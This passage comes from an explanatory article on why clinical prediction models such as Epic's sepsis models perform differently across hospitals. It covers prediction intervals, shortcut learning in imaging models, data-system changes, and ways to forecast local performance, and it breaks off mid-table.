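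At one hospital, two different rules for which scores to count gave results of 0.62 and 0.87, and Epic's documented range lies between them. Even if the patients had been identical, a reader of the brief could not have forecast the Michigan result without knowing which scores Epic had counted.

Timing had a similar effect on the PPV in Houston, where Ostermayer and colleagues studied 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. With the threshold at 6, 31% of the patients with an alert had sepsis at some point in their stay, but only 7.6% developed it within six hours after the alert. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun. The alert went off in 5% of visits, compared with 18% of the Michigan stays at the same threshold.

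### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the Michigan findings. In Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, a company representative makes three main points:

- The researchers had not allowed for the tuning that a hospital should do before it uses the model.
- Their threshold was low. It would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, but doctors and nurses on the wards would need a higher one with fewer false alerts.
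- The model was not secret. Administrators could see the full formula and inputs on their own systems, and customers could read about its accuracy and training on Epic's website.

The point about thresholds is fair for the number of false alerts, but it doesn't explain the AUROC of 0.63, which covers every threshold. A higher threshold would also have caught fewer than 33% of cases. According to Jercich, Epic also called the configuration hypothetical, but Kamran and colleagues report that the hospital's operations committee had chosen a threshold of 6 for its alerts. If Dutta and colleagues are right that version 1 has fixed coefficients, tuning could not have changed the ranking much either.

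Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. These are the patients with sepsis who triggered an alert but did not get antibiotics in time. The hospital would have had to respond to 6,971 alerts to find them, or 38 for each patient.

The point about access matters more for a deployer, because a customer who looked at the formula could have seen that antibiotics were an input. Epic's statement therefore suggests that customers could have used more than the AUROC in the brief.

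### Nine hospitals in one network

One disappointing hospital could be an exception. Lyons and colleagues (2023) tested version 1 on more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals in a single US network. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises their results, and Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, obtained the figures for each hospital:

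| Hospital | A | B | H | G | D | F | E | C | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis rate | 12.0% | 12.1% | 6.5% | 5.2% | 7.7% | 7.2% | 8.2% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| AUROC | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

No hospital reached the bottom of Epic's range. Each one contributed at least 33,000 encounters, so chance explains very little of the spread.

A tenth hospital can calculate a 95% prediction interval from these nine results, as in the earlier example with five invented ones. The mean is 0.65, the standard deviation is 0.069 and the multiplier for nine sites is 2.31, so the interval is 0.65 ± 2.31 × 0.069 × √(1 + 1/9), or about 0.49 to 0.82.

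The model could therefore be anything from useless to fairly good at the tenth hospital. Its chance of reaching 0.76 there is about one in eleven. This assumes that the tenth hospital resembles the other nine about as much as they resemble each other, but a hospital outside the network may well differ more.

A confidence interval for the average uses the same data but leaves out the 1 under the square root. It is 0.65 ± 2.31 × 0.069 × √(1/9), or 0.60 to 0.71. This range shows how precisely we can estimate the average of all similar hospitals from these nine. Three of the nine are at or below the lower end and two are above the upper end, which is normal because the interval doesn't describe individual hospitals.

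More data narrows the confidence interval much more than the prediction interval. With 900 hospitals and the same spread, the confidence interval would shrink to about half a percentage point either side of the mean. The prediction interval would still run from about 0.52 to 0.79, because the hospitals would still differ.

Lee, Won and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, found a large difference of this kind across 34 studies of sepsis models. The average AUROC was 0.91, with a confidence interval of 0.89 to 0.93 and a prediction interval of 0.66 to 0.98.

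A careful reader could have made a similar calculation from Epic's brief. Patel and colleagues list 0.76 to 0.83 as a confidence interval, while other accounts call it a range. If it was a range and the third site was halfway between the other two, the prediction interval runs from 0.62 to 0.97, using a multiplier of 4.30 because there are only three sites. Michigan's 0.63 is just inside, but three of the nine network hospitals are below the interval. So the brief had enough information to show that its figure was very uncertain, but the midpoint of the forecast would still have been far too high.

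Lyons and colleagues also found that the model did worse in hospitals where sepsis was more common, where more patients had several illnesses, and where more had cancer. They suggest that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients, and that such models may be most useful in hospitals whose patients are less severely ill.

A hospital that knows its own sepsis rate could try to use it to predict the AUROC. Across the nine hospitals, the correlation between the two is −0.80. A straight line fitted to the nine points predicts an AUROC of 0.67 for the Michigan hospital, where the sepsis rate was 6.6%, with a prediction interval of about 0.56 to 0.78. That interval contains the actual result of 0.63 and is a third narrower than the interval without the sepsis rate. But the correlation depends heavily on hospitals A and B. Without them it is only −0.21, so most hospitals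 would learn little from their sepsis rate.

### Why no model is ever simply "validated"

Hospitals often ask whether a model has been validated, but Van Calster and colleagues argue that there is no yes-or-no answer, because each external validation covers one population in one place and period. Patients and measurements differ between places and change over time.

Seven expert radiologists examined the same 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia and agreed unanimously on only 52, so a model's measured accuracy would depend on whose labels the evaluator used. Models predicting kidney injury, built on patients from US veterans' hospitals in 2003, kept an AUROC of about 0.75 until 2012, but they increasingly overestimated the risk while the share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

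Van Calster and colleagues also reject two common criteria for calling a model validated. One is that its AUROC exceeds a figure such as 0.7 or 0.8, and the other is that the confidence interval from the new test contains the developer's figure. Version 2 of Epic's model would meet both criteria in Boston, but a hospital there that accepts only five alerts per case should still leave it off.

Tests at other sites can help a hospital even though no number of them can guarantee that a model will work at its own. Van Calster and colleagues accept that good results from tens of varied, recent sites would be important and reassuring, though still not a guarantee. The hospital needs a prediction interval narrow enough to support a decision, and the interval for version 1 was too wide.

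### Other Epic tools

The sepsis model might be unusually hard to transfer. Patel and colleagues searched for outside tests of all of Epic's predictive tools and found 22 studies published up to August 2025. They pooled the AUROCs for five tools, and two more had one study each:

| Tool | Epic's AUROC | Outside AUROC | Lowest and highest | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration index | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 | 15 |
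| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.72 | 11 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 | 7 |
| End-of-life care index | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 | 2 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | – | 1 |
| Admission from emergency department | none listed | 0.84 | – | 1 |

The outside figures are 0.01 to about 0.15 lower than Epic's, so a hospital can't correct for the difference by subtracting a standard amount from every documented AUROC.

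The deterioration index predicts which patients on a ward will need intensive care or die. Its documented average AUROC was almost the same as the average in tests at other sites, but a forecast for a single hospital is still uncertain. Three of the 15 tests covered small groups of COVID-19 patients. The other 12 have a mean AUROC of 0.79, with a prediction interval of 0.70 to 0.89. Seven of those 12 were at hospitals in the Yale New Haven system, and even within that system the AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85.

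On general inpatients, the readmission model performed almost as well as documented, with a simple average of 0.72 across five tests compared with Epic's 0.73. The lowest figure, 0.51, comes from 467 patients receiving antibiotics at home, and another test covered only cancer patients. This fits the earlier finding that discrimination tends to fall more in distantly related populations. Two of the three tests of the end-of-life index also covered only cancer patients, but the third, on 215,731 people aged 65 or over, found 0.82 instead of the documented 0.89.

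The end-of-life index also shows that the same alert threshold can perform very differently in different populations. At a score of 45, it caught 63% of deaths among patients with advanced cancer, with a PPV of 38%, and 23% of deaths among the older adults, with a PPV of 22%.

The average for the sepsis model is less reliable than a total of 922,754 encounters would imply, because it comes from three studies, two of which cover overlapping periods at the same Michigan hospital. It also leaves out the study that found 0.83 with diagnosis codes. Patel and colleagues warn that the average may instead be too high, since researchers may be less likely to publish poor results. Their review excluded studies that didn't report an AUROC, which may have removed some unfavourable ones.

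The review can't show whether Epic's documents forecast calibration, because most of the studies didn't report it.

### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and Epic trained it on the Sepsis-3 definition, which outside researchers also use. A hospital can refit the model to its own past patients and their outcomes, and Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters.

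There are two accounts of Epic's own results at three health systems. Epic staff gave an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 in an online meeting with the team that tested version 2 in 2026. Dutta and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, and a PPV of 14% to 20% at the threshold that catches 60% of cases.

In that 2026 test, Wong and colleagues collected 227,091 encounters from four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned the model. The alert rates and net benefits below follow from their figures:

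| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Large teaching hospital | Large teaching hospital | Six teaching and community hospitals | Safety-net hospital |
| Sepsis rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Patients with an alert | 19% | 15% | 8% | 5% |
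| Net benefit per 1,000 at p = 10% | 6 | 26 | 14 | 6 |
| Net benefit per 1,000 at p = 20% | −17 | 11 | 5 | 0 |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. It also depended less on doctors having already recognised the sepsis. When the team counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

Version 1's AUROC at these sites ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The best result was just above the prediction interval of 0.49 to 0.82 from the nine network hospitals, and slightly above Epic's documented range. Version 1 therefore performed as well as documented in the brief in at least one place, but a hospital could not reliably tell from the brief whether it would get the same performance.

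### Which quantities the documents forecast

Epic's AUROC for version 2 was a reasonable forecast of results at other sites. The four results average 0.87, close to Epic's documented range of 0.83 to 0.86, although they extend both below and above it. If that range came from three sites with evenly spaced AUROCs, the prediction interval would be 0.77 to 0.92, which contains all four results.

This success can't be credited to the documents alone, because each health system had refitted the model to its own outcomes. Wong and colleagues say they can't judge how it would have performed without refitting. The alerts were also live during the test, so doctors may have ordered more cultures and antibiotics for flagged patients. Those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so the accuracy may be somewhat inflated. But sepsis rates did not change after the switch to version 2, which makes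 a large effect less likely.

The Boston test by Tuttle and colleagues is a fairer check because it used the version without local tuning and kept the scores hidden from staff. The AUROC of 0.86 was within both of Epic's ranges, and the PPV of 14.5%, at a threshold that caught 62% of cases, was within the documented 14% to 20%. These results come from only one health system.

The documented PPV was less accurate at the four tuned systems. Whether that matters depends on the hospital's minimum standard. If a hospital wants at least one in ten alerts to be correct, the documented range supports turning the alert on, and all four systems met that standard. If it wants one in five, the range suggests that the alert will at best just meet the standard, but Oregon and Emory clearly exceeded it, MetroHealth just met it, and Michigan fell well short. A hospital relying on the documents might therefore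 have rejected an alert that would have met its standard.

Ranking the sites by AUROC also put them in the wrong order of usefulness. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but at p = 10% its net benefit was less than a quarter of Oregon's. Oregon had more than three times as many cases per 1,000 patients, so the model found many more of them at the same sensitivity. A hospital could anticipate this from its own sepsis rate.

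The documents were least helpful for choosing an alert threshold. Epic's suggested starting score of 25 caught about 60% of cases in Boston, but it was too high to catch as many in Michigan, and at Emory it would have produced extra false alerts. Fine-tuning changes what a score means, so no single threshold in a brief can be right for every tuned version.

A hospital also needs to know which definition of sepsis a documented figure uses. Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained version 2 silently in the Mass General Brigham system, on 198,494 encounters, and scored it against three definitions:

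| Definition | Sepsis rate | AUROC | PPV at the best-balanced threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, common in research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1, for Medicare quality reports | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event, for public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The best-balanced threshold is the score with the best trade-off between sensitivity and specificity for each definition, and for Sepsis-3 it was 9. With the same patients and scores, changing the definition alone changed the AUROC by 0.09, almost as much as the difference between the best and worst of the four health systems. SEP-1 gave the highest AUROC but a lower PPV than Sepsis-3, so a hospital comparing two briefs that used different definitions could prefer the wrong one.

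Results also differed by ward. For predicting sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A hospital that plans to use the alert only in intensive care should therefore expect a lower AUROC than the figure in a brief that covers all patients together.

Staff workload was even harder to forecast from a PPV that counts each hospital stay once. When Wong and colleagues counted every score over the threshold as an alert, they found 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours cut the total substantially, but most of the remaining alerts were false.

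## Causes of failure and whether disclosure would have revealed them

Epic knew that its first sepsis model had learned from billing codes and took antibiotic orders as an input, so a fuller brief could have warned hospitals about both. Other models fail for reasons that no document could have contained. The causes fall into three groups:

- facts that the developer knew and could have disclosed;
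- facts about the model or its data that the developer had not noticed;
- facts that arose after the developer wrote the document, or that only the deployer knows.

### Facts the developer knew

Developers know how they decided which cases to count as positive. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Software labelled both hospitals' images from the radiologists' reports. The rule for Mount Sinai was looser and counted an image as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images.

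A hospital that read about the looser labelling rule could infer that a model trained at Mount Sinai would predict too much pneumonia elsewhere. It could not infer by how much, because Mount Sinai's patients were also sicker. Most of their X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use when a patient is too unstable to go to the radiology department. The developer could narrow the estimate by relabelling a sample of reports under the stricter rule and publishing the pneumonia rate under each rule.

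When several things differ at once, even the direction can be wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained models on the NIH images and tested them on images from Stanford and Hanoi that panels of radiologists had labelled. Labels that software extracts from reports contain more errors than a panel's, so a reader who knew their origin might expect the AUROC to rise at both places, as fewer correct predictions would count as mistakes. For one of the models it did rise in Hanoi, from 0.83 to 0.89, but at Stanford it fell from 0.86 to 0.82. (The starting figures differ because the two places labelled different findings.)

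Knowing about the labels would also not have let Stanford predict the results at a fixed threshold. With a threshold chosen on NIH data, the same model detected 42% of oedema (fluid in the lungs) cases at NIH but only one of 121 at Stanford, although it still ranked the Stanford images well, with an AUROC above 0.82.

A developer can also know that an input reflects what clinicians have already done. A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, is often treated with a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues note that many NIH images labelled as pneumothorax show these tubes. A model could learn to detect the tube, which is easy to see, and then miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

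Suppose a developer reports a sensitivity of 80% and discloses that 80% of its positive images show a tube. The model may have caught every case with a tube and none of the others, or, if the tube made no difference, 80% of both. An emergency department could therefore tell that its own sensitivity would probably be lower than documented, but the figure could be anywhere from zero to 80%. The developer already has the images without tubes, and reporting sensitivity for them would narrow the range a great deal.

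Clues of this kind can also lie outside the image. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang (2025) used patients' clinical context to estimate how likely a finding was before the X-ray. Models did worse among patients with a high estimate, and also when Wang broke the link between that context and the label. A hospital that plans to use a model mainly on high-risk patients should ask for results in that group.

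The hospital should ask the vendor who decided that a case was positive, whether "possible" counted, and which inputs exist only because a clinician already suspected or treated the condition. The vendor should also give the error rates without those inputs. To measure the remaining error, the hospital needs its own clinicians to label some of its cases, including patients not yet treated.

### Facts the developer did not know

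A developer can be completely honest about an image model and still leave out the main reason it will do worse elsewhere, because nobody has noticed which parts of the image the model uses. Zech and colleagues trained three versions of a pneumonia model, a convolutional neural network of a type widely used for images. They tested each version on new patients from NIH and Mount Sinai and on 3,807 images from a hospital network in Indiana. The AUROCs were:

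| Trained at | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

A developer could have published the 0.931 in good faith, since it was measured on patients the model had never seen. But the same model scored only 0.733 on the NIH patients alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone.

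The pooled figure is higher because the model also gets credit for telling the hospitals apart. If one image with pneumonia and one without are drawn at random from the pooled test set, the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH nearly three quarters of the time. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all of these pairs right and ties on most of the others, so it reaches an AUROC of 0.861 without using anything in the images.

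A separate network correctly identified the hospital from the X-ray for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place on the patient to show left and right, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

To find out whether this shortcut does harm, the team assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Exactly 5% of the patients in every set had pneumonia, and only the split between the hospitals varied:

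| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUROC at the two hospitals, pooled | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.90 | 0.64 |

The better a model did in the pooled test, the worse it did in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so each of its figures has a margin of error of about 0.09 and the exact order may be due to chance. But the gap between the two tests was statistically significant for all four unbalanced sets and almost zero for the balanced one.

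A model that relies on a shortcut has a documented figure that is too high, but it may still be the best model available. Of the three versions, the one trained on both hospitals' full data had the largest gap between its own test and Indiana, but also the highest AUROC in Indiana.

The team found another clue only when they looked through the images by hand. Mount Sinai's emergency department and its wards used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images had inverted colours, so air looked white. A network could tell the two departments apart every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% compared with 33%). The hospital's radiology staff presumably knew about the scanners, but had no reason to think the scanners mattered to a pneumonia model.

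Pooled tests can also hide plain mistakes. Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, checked their own system for grading liver scarring on 460 MRI examinations from three scanners. In a pooled test, where every scanner contributed training data, one of their models detected cirrhosis on the third scanner with an AUROC of 0.726. When they left that scanner out of the training data, the AUROC fell to 0.171, meaning the model ranked a patient with cirrhosis below one without it about 83% of the time. Looking for the reason, they found that a processing error had removed the liver from a quarter of the examinations. They then simulated similar errors, which barely changed the pooled test results. A model card written in good faith before the second test would have reported the AUROC of 0.726.

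Newer models have not solved the problem. Many developers now adapt a foundation model, a large model trained on a broad collection of images, to their specific task. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten such models for microscope slides. A simple classifier using the output of one of them, Phikon-v2, identified the hospital a slide came from 99% of the time and the cancer type 83% of the time.

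Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, ran an experiment closely resembling the pneumonia one with six pathology foundation models. They gradually strengthened the link between hospital and diagnosis in the training slides and kept the test slides free of it. Accuracy fell in most cases, although two models held up well on one set of breast cancer slides. A standard statistical correction for differences between hospitals lowered the overall score in 34 of 48 combinations of model, method and dataset.

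Choosing a different model design may not help much. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared several designs across public X-ray datasets and found none consistently robust. Performance loss depended more on which two datasets were involved than on the design.

Some evidence points the other way. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reports encouraging results for three foundation models, particularly after training on a few slides with varied stains. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes extra training that reduced the influence of the hospital in every model tested. That result mostly concerns how the models group images, so a hospital can't use it to predict diagnostic accuracy.

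A model that can identify which hospital an image came from does not necessarily fail for that reason. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure in Brain MRI* (Luu and Tuchinov, 2026) studied how well models recognised the type of scan across 17 public datasets. Most models failed on new datasets because the features that distinguished the scan types differed from one dataset to another. Removing the traces of each dataset's origin did not help. A hospital should therefore ask for results at new sites even if a vendor reports that it has removed site signals from its model.

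A vendor may instead offer heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. Chapagai and colleagues found that, with the better of their two models, the heatmap's peak fell inside the abnormal area for 58% of the Stanford findings. Radiologists asked to mark a point placed it inside the area for 89%. Combining the heatmaps with the model's confidence hardly improved error detection at any hospital, and in Hanoi it made detection slightly worse for one model.

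The most useful results to request from the vendor are those from leaving each hospital and each scanner out of the training data in turn, along with the outcome rate at each. If the pooled AUROC is well above the AUROC at every individual site, the model may be benefiting from telling sites apart. But these results cover only the vendor's scanners. Deployers still have to test the model on their own images with known diagnoses, because images alone can't show whether the relationship between images and outcomes has changed.

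### Facts that came later or that only the deployer knows

The rise in sepsis alerts at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic had at least two causes. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of the healthier patients. The 24 hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied had 3,525 fewer patients three weeks after the first case than three weeks before it. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share of patients with an alert only from 9% to 14%. The share reached 21%, so the rest of the rise must have come from a change in the remaining patients.

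Even a hospital that knew a pandemic was coming could not have used another hospital's figures to predict how much its own share of patients with an alert would rise. That share generally rose at larger hospitals, but the changes at smaller ones were mixed. Accurate alerts might not have helped much either, because many hospitals had designed their sepsis response around bacterial infections.

A vendor could say how alert numbers changed in earlier surges, such as a bad flu season. The hospital has to count its own alerts, and someone there needs the authority to pause them. Daily alerts across the 24 hospitals did not rise in the first week after the first case. Compared with the week of that case, they were 13% higher in the second week after it and 48% higher in the third, so a daily count would have given some warning.

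A change in software can harm a model's performance more than a change in patients. MIMIC-III, a widely used database, covers intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital that replaced its record system in 2008. The new system gave every measurement a different code. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045. A model that relied on the old codes would have received no heart-rate data after the switch, although nurses were still measuring heart rate.

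The public version of MIMIC-III disguises dates to protect patients. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, obtained the real years for 21,877 stays and predicted deaths from the first 24 hours of data. For each year, they trained models on all earlier years and tested them on that year's patients. The AUROC of a random forest, a common type of model, fell by as much as 0.29 from its level in the first test year. Experts then grouped the 181 codes in the data into 68 clinical concepts, so that both codes for heart rate were combined into one input, and the largest fall shrank to 0.06.

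A developer who used only the public data would have been unlikely to see this. When Nestor and colleagues shuffled the years together, as most studies of MIMIC-III do, the random forest had an AUROC of 0.82 on the original codes. When they kept the years in their real order, its AUROC averaged 0.76 and varied widely from year to year. With the grouped inputs, the two figures were almost the same (0.86 and 0.85).

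A hospital can ask the vendor whether the model reads codes or clinical concepts, and whether anyone gets a warning when an input stops arriving. Only the hospital knows when it will change its records software, so its staff should check after each change that every input still reaches the model with plausible values.

Changes in routine are harder to notice because nobody announces them to the people in charge of the model. In 2004, one blood pressure measurement began to appear more often in the Boston records. The inputs to the study's models included whether staff had taken a measurement in a given hour and how long ago they had last taken it, so more frequent measurement changed the inputs even if the patients were the same. A ward manager who schedules extra observations has no reason to think about the sepsis alert, and the vendor will not hear about the change.

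### When a model changes the outcomes it predicts

A successful alert can also make its own documented figures out of date. In the Boston test of Epic's second sepsis model, staff could not see the scores. Suppose a similar hospital switches the alert on, and early treatment prevents half of the 20 cases that the alert catches per 1,000 patients. A later test would give these results:

| Per 1,000 patients | Scores hidden | Staff act on alerts |
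|---|---|---|
| Alert, sepsis | 20 | 10 |
| Alert, no sepsis | 120 | 130 |
| No alert, sepsis | 13 | 13 |
| PPV | 14% | 7% |
| Sensitivity | 61% | 43% |
| Net benefit at p = 10% | 6.7 | −4.4 |

The alert has prevented ten cases of sepsis, and each of those patients now counts as a false alert. Every measure in the table is worse, and a hospital that relied on net benefit would switch the alert off. If the model gave probabilities, it would also seem to overestimate risk, because 23 patients developed sepsis instead of 33.

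Refitting the model to these records could do harm. The new version would learn that the kinds of patients staff treated early rarely develop sepsis, so it would give them lower scores. Staff would then stop getting alerts for the patients who had benefited most.

The measured PPV can also be too high, because an alert may prompt the orders for cultures and antibiotics that help to define a case of sepsis. If ten of the 120 patients with false alerts counted as cases for this reason, the PPV would rise from 14% to 21% without any benefit to patients.

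A hospital should therefore ask the vendor whether staff could see the alerts during its tests and, if so, how they responded. If the alerts were hidden, the figures measure how well the model predicts when nobody intervenes, and the hospital should not expect to reproduce them once its staff respond. How much they change depends on how quickly staff respond and how well the treatment works, which the vendor can't know in advance. To tell whether the model is failing, the hospital has to compare outcomes for similar patients with and without the alert, for example by introducing it on some wards before others.

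## Running the model on local records without outcomes

Comparing outcomes takes months, and a hospital usually has to decide about a sepsis alert sooner. Before deciding, it can send the developer some figures about its patients, or run the model in the background and study the scores. Neither requires knowing which patients developed sepsis, but each method of using this information to predict how well the model will work there depends on an assumption the hospital can't fully check.

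### Exchanging summary statistics

Reweighting the source data by inverse odds requires patient records from both places. El-Hay and Yanover (2022), in *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics*, need only averages from the target. Their method has three steps:

1. The hospital sends summary figures for its patients, such as the share over 70 and the share with kidney disease.
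2. The developer, who has full records with outcomes, gives each of its own patients a weight so that the weighted averages match the hospital's figures. Many sets of weights usually achieve this, and the developer picks the set closest to equal weights.
3. The developer runs the model on its own patients and recalculates the AUROC, or another measure, using the weights. The result is the forecast for the hospital.

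Entropy measures how close the weights are to equal. If w_i is the weight of patient i, z_i is the list of that patient's characteristics and μ is the list of the hospital's averages, the developer solves:

maximise −Σ w_i log w_i, subject to Σ w_i z_i = μ, Σ w_i = 1 and no negative weights

The solution always has the form w_i ∝ exp(ν · z_i), where ν contains one number for each figure the hospital sent. The computer has to find only those numbers, even if the developer has data on a million patients.

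Suppose, as before, that 60% of the hospital's patients are over 70 and 30% have kidney disease, so its averages don't show how many have both. If the developer's patients are spread evenly over the four possible groups, the method gives:

| | Developer's patients | Hospital's patients, as estimated | Weight compared with equal weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 70 with kidney disease | 25% | 18% | 0.72 |
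| Over 70 only | 25% | 42% | 1.68 |
| Kidney disease only | 25% | 12% | 0.48 |
| Neither | 25% | 28% | 1.12 |

The estimate that 18% of patients are over 70 and have kidney disease is the product of the 60% who are over 70 and the 30% who have kidney disease. Age and kidney disease are unrelated among the developer's patients, and the weights keep them unrelated. If the model makes the wrong decision for 40% of patients with both characteristics and 10% of everyone else, the forecast error rate is 15%. But if all the hospital's kidney patients are over 70, the actual rate is 19%.

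The method therefore relies on the source for whatever the hospital's figures don't specify. El-Hay and Yanover call this the proximity assumption, and they also assume overlap. They tested the method on simulated data with ten inputs and 5,000 patients. The AUROC was about 0.85 in the source and 0.73 in the target, so a hospital that used the source figure would have overestimated the AUROC by more than 0.11. The method's estimates were off by an average of 0.011 when the correlations between inputs were similar in both places, and 0.043 when they differed strongly.

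The simulation also included an outcome-relationship shift, in which one input's effect on the outcome was 80% smaller in the target and another's was 20% smaller. The method handled this shift because it had separate target averages for patients with and without the outcome. A hospital can supply these only if it already knows its patients' outcomes. If it sends overall averages instead, all source patients with the same inputs get the same weight. The outcome risk for any given set of inputs then stays the same as in the source, so the forecast leaves out any outcome-relationship shift.

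Tests on real patients gave mostly good results. El-Hay and Yanover built models of complications from ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, on English patients over 34 and forecast the AUROC for younger ones. The forecasts were close, although complications were less than half as common among the younger patients (7.3% compared with 16.1%). In another test, they used British primary care records and published summary figures to forecast how well three stroke risk scores would work in other databases. For one score, the forecast's confidence interval overlapped the actual AUROC in three of six databases. In two more, the forecast was closer to the actual AUROC than the British AUROC was. They left out two further databases because the published study had not reported the necessary figures.

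El-Hay, Reps and Yanover ran a larger test in *Estimating model performance on external data sources from their summary statistics*, using five US databases with between 205,789 and 3.3 million patients treated for depression. For each database, they built models of five outcomes, including fractures and seizures, and estimated how well the models would perform in the other four databases. Some models used only age and sex, and others added 84 items of medical history. For most of the larger models, the estimated AUROC was closer to the actual one than the developer's own figure was, but for the age-and-sex models it was sometimes further away.

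The team also reports very accurate estimates of the Brier score, but this is a weak test because the outcomes occurred in only 0.3% to 4.6% of patients. When an outcome is that rare, its rate nearly determines the Brier score.

If some of the hospital's patients have a condition that none of the developer's patients has, no weighting can reproduce the hospital's average. El-Hay and Yanover then accept an approximate match, which several different sets of weights may produce. The software in the larger test is stricter. It checks for overlap first and gives no estimate if any characteristic still differs by more than 0.1 standard deviations after weighting. Some of the larger models got no estimate for this reason. Patients' ages differed greatly between the databases, with 97% aged 65 or over in one and less than 1% in another.

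In some of these cases, the age-and-sex models did get an estimate, but it was worse than assuming no change. El-Hay and colleagues suspect that the databases differed greatly in ways that age and sex alone could not reveal. A hospital should therefore send figures on more characteristics than the model uses, because the extra figures help the developer notice when a forecast is unsafe.

The hospital has to ask the developer to do this calculation, because it requires the source patients' records, which an ordinary model card doesn't contain. The hospital only has to send a page of averages, and it gets a forecast back. El-Hay and colleagues expect that a real test on the target's patients will still be necessary. They recommend the method for comparing candidate models and ruling out poor ones, and a hospital choosing between vendors could use it the same way.

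### Counting alerts

A hospital that runs the model without showing staff the scores learns exactly how many alerts it would get. If it also knows its outcome rate, it can set an upper limit on the PPV, as hospital B did:

PPV ≤ outcome rate / alert rate

In the Boston data, 140 of every 1,000 patients had an alert and 33 had sepsis. Even if the alert had caught every case, only 33 of the 140 alerts (24%) could have been correct, and in fact 14.5% were. A similar hospital that wanted at least one in four alerts to be correct could therefore have rejected this threshold without looking up individual patients' outcomes. This limit holds whatever the relationship between inputs and outcomes, as long as the outcome rate is for the same patients and uses the same definition of sepsis.

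If the model gives probabilities, the hospital can also compare their average with its outcome rate. Hospital B would learn from this that the model overestimates risk there, but not for which patients.

### The model-based c-statistic

The scores also show how easy the hospital's patients are to rank. The model-based c-statistic measures this as the AUROC the model would have if its predicted risks were exactly right.

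In a pair of patients with risks of 0.60 and 0.10, the chance that the first has the outcome and the second doesn't is 0.60 × 0.90, or 0.54. The model would then have ranked them correctly. The chance of the reverse is 0.10 × 0.40, or 0.04. (If both patients have the outcome, or neither does, the pair doesn't count towards the AUROC.) The model-based c-statistic adds up these chances over all pairs:

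c = Σ p_high (1 − p_low) / Σ [p_high (1 − p_low) + p_low (1 − p_high)]

Here p_high and p_low are the higher and lower risk in each pair, and pairs with equal risks count as half right. For four patients with risks of 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, the calculation is:

| Pair | Ranked correctly | Ranked wrongly |
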